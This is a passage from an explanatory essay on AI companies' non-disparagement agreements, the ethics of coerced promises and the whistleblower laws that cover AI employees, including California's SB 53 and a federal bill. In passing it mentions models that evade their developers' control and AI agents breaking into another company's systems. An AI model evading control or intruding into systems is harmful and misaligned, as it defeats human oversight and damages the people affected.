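Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 because he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", refused to sign. He told the New York Times, in a story the NZ Herald carried, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about $2 million. The lower figure is better supported because it is his own estimate, and the higher one may be that estimate rounded up. Neither figure is exact, since shares in a private company have no daily market price.

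He expected to lose the money. He later explained in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, that refusing to sign had also left him free to describe the paperwork, because he had never agreed to the clause that forbade people to mention it. Keeping the arrangement secret therefore depended on nearly everyone signing. The size of the public reaction surprised him. OpenAI changed its policy in response, and he kept his equity.

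Kokotajlo risked $1.7 million for the freedom to dissent. According to TIME, confidentiality agreements still bound him after he left, so he was not free to disclose everything he knew.

### The reversal of May 2024

On 18 May, the day after Piper's story appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would not take anyone's vested equity, whether or not they signed. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

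The documents in Vox make these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day condition in a single plain sentence. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company its powers over equity. Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman knew. That inference is a little hasty, because chief executives sign long legal documents written by others, and some don't read them closely. But Altman was responsible for the terms even if he hadn't read them, and that excuse is weaker for Kwon because his letter was short.

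On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard paperwork. A spokesperson apologised for not changing the language sooner.

The company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. It probably kept these because otherwise it would have had to stay quiet about people who were free to criticise it.

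It is unclear how many people OpenAI released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says "a majority" of past employees. *OpenAI Fallout*, a forum post, pointed out that the company hadn't said "all", and suspected that the email had not gone to some prominent safety researchers. This guess was hard to check, since anyone left out would still be forbidden to say so. To get round this problem, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free of such obligations announce it publicly. Outsiders could then wonder whether those who announced nothing were still bound, although some of them might not have bothered.

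Vox also complained that OpenAI hadn't promised to let its critics take part in tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. A former employee with most of her savings in OpenAI shares might reasonably have wanted the company to promise that it wouldn't.

### Anthropic's severance terms

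In the summer of 2024, Anthropic faced questions about its own agreements. Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign the right-to-warn letter by name, had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* says that when he left, he signed a "concealed non-disparagement" for a cash payment. He had no equity that the company could threaten, and he thought nothing about the deal was shady. But he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered refusing to sign. When the subject came up in public, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it did.

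Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied terms forbidding criticism to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements, which give departing employees extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

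Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the agreements he had seen plainly told people never to mention the non-disparagement clause. He thought McCandlish was misdescribing them as unclear. McCandlish then wrote that everyone was now free to talk about having signed, "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure previously preventing it". Nanda's word "concealed" also supports Habryka. At least some of the agreements seem to have been secret by design, and "unclear" was too gentle a word for them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

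The terms of the two companies differed most in what an employee lost by refusing:

| | OpenAI, before May 2024 | Anthropic, before the summer of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the promise appeared | Standard exit paperwork | Severance agreements and some contracts outside the US |
| What a leaver got for signing | Equity she had already earned | Extra pay |
| What she risked by refusing | That equity, or the chance to sell it | The extra pay |
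| Whether she could mention the promise | No | Not under some of the agreements |

In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules for increasingly capable models. The company said it would not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, or forbid anyone to reveal that such a clause exists. This protects more people than Nanda's release did, but less securely, because Anthropic can revise its policy at will but can't take back a release without the other person's agreement. An employee who relies on the promise should check that the version in force still contains it, or ask for the same words in her contract.

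Promises like these are common outside AI too. Shen (2024), a lawyer, writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that employers have routinely put non-disparagement clauses into separation agreements for years. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably not the only AI companies to have used them. But outsiders can't count how many people have signed a clause that forbids them to mention it, which is one reason the first principle of the right-to-warn letter was addressed to AI companies in general.

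### Gilbert on promises made under threat

Suppose the researcher signs within the week and keeps her $1 million. A year later, the journalist asks her whether her former company's methods will work. Gilbert argues in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* that a promise made under threat can be a real promise and can oblige the person who made it. Many people would deny one or the other and say that the researcher owes the company nothing.

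She starts from her view that an agreement is a joint decision. A decision made under pressure is still a decision. A shopkeeper who opens the till for a robber has decided to open it, however much he resents the choice. In the same way, two people can decide something together even when one of them has been threatened. People can say "I agreed because I had no choice" without seeming to contradict themselves.

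On Gilbert's account, the obligation to keep an agreement comes from the joint commitment that makes up the agreement, whatever the parties' reasons for entering it. She concludes that coerced agreements are possible and oblige the parties. Unless the other side releases her, a researcher coerced into an agreement always has some reason to keep her word, but Gilbert doesn't conclude that she should keep it, all things considered. When people say that a coerced promise doesn't bind, they may mean only that nobody is morally required to keep it, and Gilbert can agree with that. Gilbert treats agreements to do bad things, such as hiding a failed safety test, the same way.

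On this account, the researcher owes her silence to the company, because she made the agreement with it. Her four former teammates aren't parties to the agreement and can't reproach her for breaking it. She also hasn't agreed to believe anything, even "as a body". But she owes the company more in one way than she ever owed her team, because the company objects to her criticism in anyone's name, and so the ban covers even a remark that begins with "personally".

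She also could not cancel the agreement without the other party's consent. OpenAI's former employees got that consent when the company wrote to them in May 2024, and Nanda got the consent he needed by asking for it.

### Whether the company has any complaint

Lefkowitz thinks a coerced promise can make a rebuke intelligible without giving anyone a reason to keep it, as with Jack and the burglar who made him promise not to call the police. The disagreement with Gilbert matters most when the researcher has no good reason to speak. Suppose she criticises the company only because a tabloid has offered her $500, and a manager tells her, "But you agreed not to." On Gilbert's view, the agreement gave her a reason to stay silent, and her wish for $500 doesn't outweigh it. On Lefkowitz's view, she may have behaved shabbily, but not because she broke the agreement.

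She could answer the manager, "You had no right to ask for that." This seems a complete answer, unlike "I felt like it." It suggests that the threat leaves the company with no complaint at all, rather than one outweighed by other reasons. People answer baseless complaints too, so Gilbert could not settle the matter by replying that people need an answer only when there is a complaint to answer.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume compared a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon money to treat him with someone who promises money to a robber. Both are afraid for their lives, yet we think only the wounded man has to pay. Hume explained the difference by the public interest. If promises to surgeons didn't bind, surgeons would be less willing to treat strangers who couldn't pay at once. Robbery would be more profitable if promises to robbers were binding.

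By Hume's test, OpenAI's agreement is closer to a promise extracted by a robber. If signatures obtained this way bound people, companies would have a reason to threaten to take away pay their staff had already earned. The public would also lose criticism it needs. No useful kind of business depends on the practice, since companies managed to hire and part with researchers on other terms. Gilbert might answer that Hume explains which promises society should enforce, not which ones create an obligation between the parties. Anyone who, like Miller, finds that obligation mysterious will be content with Hume's explanation.

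### Pay already earned

Anthropic's payment to Nanda differs in kind from OpenAI's threat. A common test for telling an offer from a threat is whether a person who refuses ends up worse off than she had a right to expect. Someone who refused Anthropic's severance terms kept everything she had earned, while someone who refused OpenAI's could lose things that were already hers.

The difference also affects what we can learn from a signature. The researcher values her freedom to criticise at $50,000. She will refuse if the company offers her $20,000 in severance for her silence, but if it offers $80,000 she may accept and be glad of the deal. If it instead threatens to take her $1 million, she may sign even though she thinks the exchange is terrible, and we learn only that the threat was large enough.

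A defender of OpenAI could say that the equity came with this condition from the start, so it never fully belonged to the employee. But according to a commenter in the forum discussion *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, the only warning in the employment contract was a line requiring leavers to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their equity. An employee who read that line could expect to give up her right to sue, but she could hardly guess that she would also have to give up criticising the company for life and keep that requirement secret.

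The commenter added that contract law generally doesn't let one side spring new terms on the other, or add a term without giving something in return. OpenAI gave departing employees only what they already had. The commenter had not seen the contracts or studied California law, so this is weak evidence of what a court would have decided, and some statutes limit such terms anyway. The argument still seems right morally, because letting people keep what they already own doesn't compensate them for a promise of silence.

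Coerced promises need not count for nothing. Courts often treat a contract made under duress as voidable, which means that the threatened person may cancel it or keep it. This is better for her than if the contract were void. If the company had also promised the researcher a place in the next tender offer, for example, she couldn't hold it to that promise under a void agreement. Under a voidable one, she can insist on the sale or cancel the whole deal, while the company has no such choice. Gilbert's rule that no party can cancel alone means that the researcher needs the consent of the company that threatened her, and this is probably the least attractive consequence of Gilbert's view.

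Severance terms are harder to escape. Nanda regretted his choice, but that doesn't show that he was coerced, and people have to be able to make bargains they later regret. He asked for a release, as both Gilbert and most of her critics would advise. If Anthropic had refused and he had criticised it anyway, the company might fairly have asked for its money back.

### Whether anyone may sell silence about a danger

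A promise made freely and for a fair price may still not bind if keeping it would hurt other people. Suppose a landlord pays a plumber $500 not to tell the tenants about a gas leak. The plumber agrees freely and is happy with the money. But the tenants have a claim to know about the leak, and the plumber can't sell their claim. If the people whom an AI model could hurt have a similar claim to a warning, a researcher can't remove it by signing an agreement not to criticize the company.

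Gilbert can accept that the plumber must warn the tenants about the leak. She would say that he owes the landlord silence but should break his promise, while someone who thinks the promise is void would say that he never owed it. The two views differ on whether the landlord then has the standing to demand an apology. It would be absurd for the plumber to apologise, which suggests that he had no obligation to stay silent. Gilbert would answer that a person can have the standing to demand an apology and still be wrong to demand one. On either view, the plumber should probably give up the $500, although the landlord hardly seems the right person to receive it.

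The researcher's case is less clear than the plumber's, because he knows that gas is leaking, while she thinks the methods have a 20% chance of working. If the company has told the public honestly how uncertain it is, people may already have most of the warning they are entitled to. If it has said that the methods will work, her doubt is closer to the plumber's news of a leak.

A ban on criticism also covers many complaints that have nothing to do with danger. If the researcher promised never to complain about her old manager's temper or the company's pay, outsiders would have little claim to hear about either. Such a promise can reasonably bind her on ordinary grievances but not on serious risks. Anthropic's 2024 commitment draws roughly this line. Similarly, doctors and lawyers promise confidentiality for good reasons, usually with some exception for grave danger to others.

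OpenAI's lifelong term was especially hard to defend because it covered events that hadn't happened yet. A researcher who signed in 2024 might read in 2034 that the company was about to release a dangerous model. The promise would forbid her to criticise the decision, even though she would be relying only on her expertise and public news reports. A confidentiality agreement at least protects facts that the company gave her. This promise would stop her from sharing her own judgement about public facts, and she would have made it without knowing what she would be keeping quiet about.

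### Why a company would pay for silence

A company that pays or threatens people to stay quiet evidently doesn't expect them to do so out of duty. If OpenAI's former staff had already thought they owed the company lifelong silence, OpenAI could have asked for it without threatening their equity.

This argument has limits. Companies also make people promise not to steal trade secrets, though nearly everyone agrees that stealing them is wrong. The contract gives the company a remedy against the few who would do it anyway. The presence of a clause is therefore weak evidence, but the size of the penalty and the secrecy are stronger evidence. A company doesn't usually need to put a departing employee's life savings at risk to get her to do what she already thinks she should, and it has no obvious reason to hide a request that its staff would find reasonable.

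Vox's sources described a firestorm inside OpenAI when current employees learned about the terms. Bloomberg's source said that some of them objected to tying the agreements to shares. A person can object to that and still think that former colleagues ought to be discreet, so the reaction doesn't show that employees thought former colleagues had no duty of silence.

The agreements also applied to people who were leaving. When an employee leaves, her commitment to her team's view has probably lapsed and any loyalty she owed the company has weakened, so a contract may be the only thing that would keep her quiet. The contracts are therefore better evidence that former employees have no recognised duty of silence than that current employees have none.

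A company also could not buy or cancel what the members of a team owe one another. If the five had agreed in January never to talk to the press, that promise would still hold even if the company sent the researcher a letter releasing them from its exit agreement.

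## What the law protects when an employee speaks

Even if the researcher has signed no promise of silence and owes her colleagues nothing, her company may be able to dismiss her for what she tells the journalist. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't help her, because it restrains governments, not private companies. She needs a statute that covers both what she said and the person she said it to. Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report facts to officials or to their own managers, and they give little protection to someone who disagrees with her company in public.

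### What Californians may report

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Many fears about AI don't involve a violation, so the law doesn't protect employees who report them. The signatories of the right-to-warn letter complained about this gap in whistleblower laws.

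Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in June 2026. He says the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on AI safety. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes his claim that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers probably chose these words because the law might not have protected a complaint about danger alone.

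California has since added protection for some reports of danger. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

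The whistleblower provisions begin at section 1107 of the Labor Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces them. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

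- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The researcher's worry about alignment could fit the last of these. On the invented figures used earlier, she puts the chance that the next model kills many people at 4%. The statute sets a minimum severity for the incident but no minimum probability, so 4% might be enough if a court considers it material. She would also need "reasonable cause to believe" that what she reports reveals a specific and substantial danger. Her credence of 0.2 alone wouldn't be reasonable cause, but the unpublished test results behind it might be.

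Critics think the threshold is too high. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to a single person. California's definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. LawAI worries that people will stay quiet because nobody can precisely calculate the harm from a new technology.

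SB 53 requires an employee to have reasonable cause, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the problem when she told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to qualify for protection. Covered employees may report a danger that comes from a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, although the newspaper lists the law as giving no protection until then. Most of the "critical safety incidents" that the law defines do involve harm that has already happened, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

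SB 53 comes closest to protecting dissent in its rule against false statements. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation to the government, including an engineer who maintains the computing clusters. LawAI says this lets employees correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks for the first time, though only by reporting to the authorities.

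Suppose the company has published a claim that its methods will work, and the researcher has a memo in which its managers admit they doubt it. She could send the memo to California's attorney general as evidence that the company misled the public. If the managers instead believe the claim and have decent reasons for it, the company has probably broken no law, and her disagreement is not a violation she can report.

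### Who may report, and to whom

Only a "covered employee" may report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, and the researcher, who works on alignment, has a good case. The engineer probably doesn't qualify, although someone who protects the models from theft might. A court may have to decide who is covered.

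The law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators narrowed the definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel convened by the governor recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies, and that the companies worried about their trade secrets.

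Gandhi's worry resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the curse is much weaker here because the law protects reports to officials and managers, not to rivals or the press. An attorney general who receives a foolish report can ignore it without publishing it.

Late changes to SB 53 also removed protection for outside evaluators. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, who both work to support AI whistleblowers, argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that evaluators are best placed to oversee models. A company can use a confidentiality agreement to stop evaluators from going to a regulator when it ignores their warning. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic can publish their findings because Anthropic agreed to it, not because SB 53 gives them that right.

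A covered employee may report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Journalists and METR aren't on the list, and the law doesn't expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

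It is also unclear what the attorney general would do with a report, since he has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organisation in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people answered, and respondents to a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually worried, but unanimity is still discouraging. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. From 2027 it must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the reports it reviews, which may show whether anyone uses the law.

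### Contracts, the internal channel and remedies

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. An agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms could not lawfully stop the researcher from taking evidence of a catastrophic risk to the attorney general while she still works at the company. But SB 53 doesn't stop a company from asking for a promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the promise doesn't restrict protected reports. The whistleblower provisions also don't mention former employees, who are the people exit agreements bind.

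Large developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share them with an officer or director accused in the report. This is better than sending a memo to a manager who can ignore it, and it gives the board a chance to hear about doubts that managers would rather keep from it.

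Under SB 53, an employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If a researcher sincerely misreads test results and her managers work out who sent the report, they might be free to punish her. On a team of five, they could identify her quickly, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly bar a company from trying.

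An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and a court can make the company pay her lawyers if she wins. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order to stop a dismissal, for example, before the case is decided, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The lawsuit is a much better deterrent than the state's fine, because the Labor Commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, which even the smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in about every ten minutes.

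### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger wouldn't need to threaten 50 people.

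In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break into another company's systems and warned a government body. Under SB 53, she would need reasonable cause to believe that such a break-in could seriously hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but few people would have predicted that much damage from it. Under the federal bill, she would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI wasn't dealing with it properly. The federal test suits a new technology much better, because people can often see that a danger is real before they can estimate the number of victims.

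The permitted recipients are regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. As in California, the list doesn't include journalists or the public. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice the pay she had lost, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

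None of this is law yet. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, but it went to a committee he doesn't chair. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee considering the bill to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

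The whistleblower proposal will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its best remaining chance is the defence bill. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that legislators were still pressing at the end of November to add limits on chip exports to that bill. If the bill's final text leaves out the whistleblower amendment, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The proposal could still pass then, because three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

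### European, securities and labour law

The European Union protects some public disclosures, unlike SB 53 and the federal bill. The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects someone who goes public if she has already reported the breach to the authorities and they didn't take appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. This protection is quite close to the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, which would let employees publish risk-related facts once other processes had failed.

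The directive protects reports of breaches, but not every worry about safety. If the researcher worked in Paris and had evidence that her company had skipped a risk assessment the AI Act requires, she might qualify, but her opinion alone that the methods will fail wouldn't be enough. An employee in California would struggle to challenge a dismissal there under European law. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders who can't find expert officials at home might take their concerns to the EU AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel. But SB 53's permitted recipients don't include a European office, so these insiders might reach better-informed officials, though with less protection.

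The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law, including through confidentiality agreements or threats to enforce them. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The rule would help the researcher if her company had told investors that the methods will work while its managers believed otherwise. She could report that to the SEC whatever she had signed, but the rule doesn't cover what she tells a newspaper.

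The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union, and this can include appeals to the public. They don't have to report a violation or go to an official. Of the American laws discussed here, the Act could therefore most easily cover public dissent, but only if the dissent has enough to do with the employees' own working lives. If the five members of the team publish a joint letter asking the company not to punish staff who raise safety concerns, the Act probably protects them. If they write only that the alignment methods will fail, the company can argue that the letter is about its product rather than their working lives.

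In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. It reasoned that they were worried about the patients, not their own working conditions. By that reasoning, a researcher who warns that a model could hurt the public has a weak claim. The Board's views shift with its membership, and in 2023 it took a broader view of protection for employees who speak up for others. The act also excludes contractors and supervisors, so a team leader may have no protection even if a researcher on the team does.

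### Four conversations

Suppose the researcher works in California and shares her doubts about the assumption with the state's attorney general, her manager, the journalist, and her followers on X. In the table, she also gives the test results to the attorney general and her manager, but gives the journalist and her followers only her opinion.

| Law | Attorney general | Manager | Journalist | Followers |
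|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected, if she has reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Same | Not protected | Not protected |
| California's general law | Protected, if she reports a violation such as a misleading statement | Same | Not protected | Not protected |
| Federal bill, if passed | Protected, if she reasonably believes the company is neglecting a substantial and specific danger | Same | Not protected | Not protected |
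| EU directive | No use to her in California | No use | No use | No use |
| SEC rule | Doesn't apply; it covers contact with the SEC | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Federal labour law | Only if she acts with or for colleagues over working conditions | Same | Same | Same |

The "protected" answers in the attorney general's column become doubtful if she gives him only her figure of one in five. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect people who provide *information*, and a number without the evidence behind it gives him little information about what the company has done.

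The law protects an employee better when she gives confidential results to an official than when she posts an opinion that reveals none. Legislators have a reason for this, even though the results could do the company far more damage. An official can check the results and keep them secret, but nobody can check whether she should give a claim a probability of 0.2 or 0.6. The arrangement works tolerably well for someone who has found a hidden test failure, but badly for someone who thinks the company is drawing the wrong conclusion from facts it has already published, because she has nothing to report.

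### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Even an employee whose report qualifies has to show that the company punished her because of it. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, says she had told colleagues that she opposed a planned feature that would let adults create erotica with ChatGPT. She worried that it would harm users, that OpenAI couldn't adequately keep adult material away from teenagers, and that its measures against child exploitation content weren't effective enough.

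OpenAI told Beiermeister it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". A spokeswoman said that Beiermeister had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections and that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. They may be right that retaliation would be hard to prove, but that difficulty doesn't show that OpenAI retaliated. Several other employees had raised concerns about the feature. If they kept their jobs, that is some evidence for OpenAI's account, though a company might tolerate objections from junior staff that it wouldn't accept from a vice president.

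When an executive loses her job soon after objecting to a product launch, the timing alone does little to prove retaliation. As a made-up example, suppose 100 executives object. Over the next few months, three lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, and companies dismiss another three for objecting. All six companies give an unrelated reason. Someone who knows only that one of these executives objected and then lost her job should put the chance of retaliation at 50%.

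SB 53 makes such cases easier to win. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main cause. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In the example, timing alone would not quite prove that the report contributed, but one email in which her manager complained about it could be enough to shift the burden to the company.

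SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks probably wouldn't have covered Beiermeister's main objection, because harm to users from erotic chats isn't a catastrophic risk under that law. California's general whistleblower law might have covered her concern about child exploitation content if she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law and had reported it to the government or someone with authority over her. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn would face a similar dispute over motive, since the company says it was punishing them for mishandling information.

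Public dissent can make it harder for an employee to win a retaliation case over a protected report. Suppose the researcher sends her test results to the attorney general on Monday, posts her doubts on X on Tuesday and loses her job on Wednesday. The company can say it dismissed her for the post, which no whistleblower law protects. If it can show convincingly that it would have dismissed her even without the report, she may lose her case.

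## What silence and dissent tell outsiders

Employees' silence is weaker evidence that they trust their company's safety methods if they have a duty of silence, because those with doubts are less likely to speak up. For example, a researcher who could lose her job over a remark to the press may tell a journalist nothing. If the journalist then calls everyone else at her company and hears no criticism of its safety methods, he may overestimate how much the staff trust them.

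### Joint commitments as a brake on science

Gilbert thinks this kind of silence can hold back science. In her essay *Collective Belief and Scientific Change* (2000), she argued that scientists who have jointly committed to a belief hesitate to question it because their colleagues may rebuke or even ostracise them. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, says Gilbert also described a less selfish motive. A scientist may value the group, depend on it for her own projects, and fear that openly denying the belief would cause a crisis in the group or break it up.

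*Science as collective knowledge* (2013) reports that on Gilbert's view a scientist must not deny the group's shared belief "without qualification", so she should be able to voice some doubts by saying they are her personal view. But Gilbert thinks the commitment to the shared belief can affect people before they say anything. Andersen quotes a passage in which Gilbert lists among its possible effects "inclining one to ignore evidence that suggests the falsity of that view". A scientist affected in this way may never look into her doubts, and then being free to voice them as a personal view doesn't help.

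People from outside a field are party to few or none of its commitments. Gilbert uses this to explain why outsiders play such a large part in scientific change.

### The bacterium behind stomach ulcers

Gilbert wrote the essay in response to the philosopher Paul Thagard's work on how doctors came to accept that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, most specialists blamed stomach acid and stress. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, found the bacterium in patients with ulcers and argued that it was the cause. The theory took about a decade to become generally accepted, and a 1994 conference on ulcers then recommended antibiotics for infected patients.

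This fits Gilbert's account, since neither man was an established ulcer specialist and many of the established ones resisted, but it also fits other accounts. The specialists who held out may have wanted better evidence. Finding a bacterium in people with ulcers doesn't prove that it causes them, and doctors waited years for good trials in which killing it stopped the ulcers from coming back. Andersen explains the success of outsiders by their education, because scientists are trained to see problems in a certain way and someone with different training may notice what they miss. Andersen also thinks that a field will resist evidence against any belief on which much of its work depends, whether or not its members have made a commitment. That makes it hard to detect any extra resistance that a commitment causes.

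The delay alone can't confirm Gilbert's claim, because it could also have happened if specialists honestly thought the bacterial theory was false. Better evidence would be letters or interviews in which specialists admitted that they had come to accept the theory but kept quiet for their colleagues' sake.

Andersen has another objection. Scientists share a norm of telling their colleagues about counterevidence, and Gilbert treats norms as joint commitments too. A scientist who finds evidence against a collective belief must then break one commitment or the other, and the theory doesn't imply that she will keep quiet. Likewise, if an AI company has seriously committed its staff to open criticism, its stated positions should do less to deter dissent.

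The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that conservatism also helps science, as Gaboardi explains. Scientists who take a framework for granted study narrow problems in a depth they would otherwise never attempt, and so they find results the framework can't explain. Similarly, a team committed to current alignment methods may be the first to find out exactly where they fail. But Kuhn was describing scientists who publish. If a company keeps its team's failures secret, the team's conservatism doesn't help outsiders learn where the methods fail.

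### Kuran on private doubt and public agreement

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how social pressure leads people to misrepresent what they want, which he calls preference falsification. When they misrepresent what they believe to be true, he calls it knowledge falsification. His explanation doesn't assume that people have a duty to stay silent. Both kinds of falsification can include pretending to agree, which makes a view look more popular than it is and makes it harder for the next person to object.

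The researcher's nod in January had this effect, even if it wasn't a lie. If some of her colleagues also privately doubted the assumption, each may have left the meeting thinking everyone else was convinced.

Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. A simplified version of his model has ten employees, nine of whom disbelieve their company's position. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. Only the first speaks, because the other eight are each waiting for at least two people to speak before them.

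Now suppose the second employee becomes slightly braver and needs only one other person to have spoken before she does. She joins the first, which prompts the third to speak, then the fourth, and so on until all nine have spoken. An outsider sees what seemed to be one crank become a large majority, although nobody has changed her mind about the position. He could hardly have predicted this, because the day before, the company looked just as united as it would have if eight of the nine had believed what it said.

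### How much silence is worth as evidence

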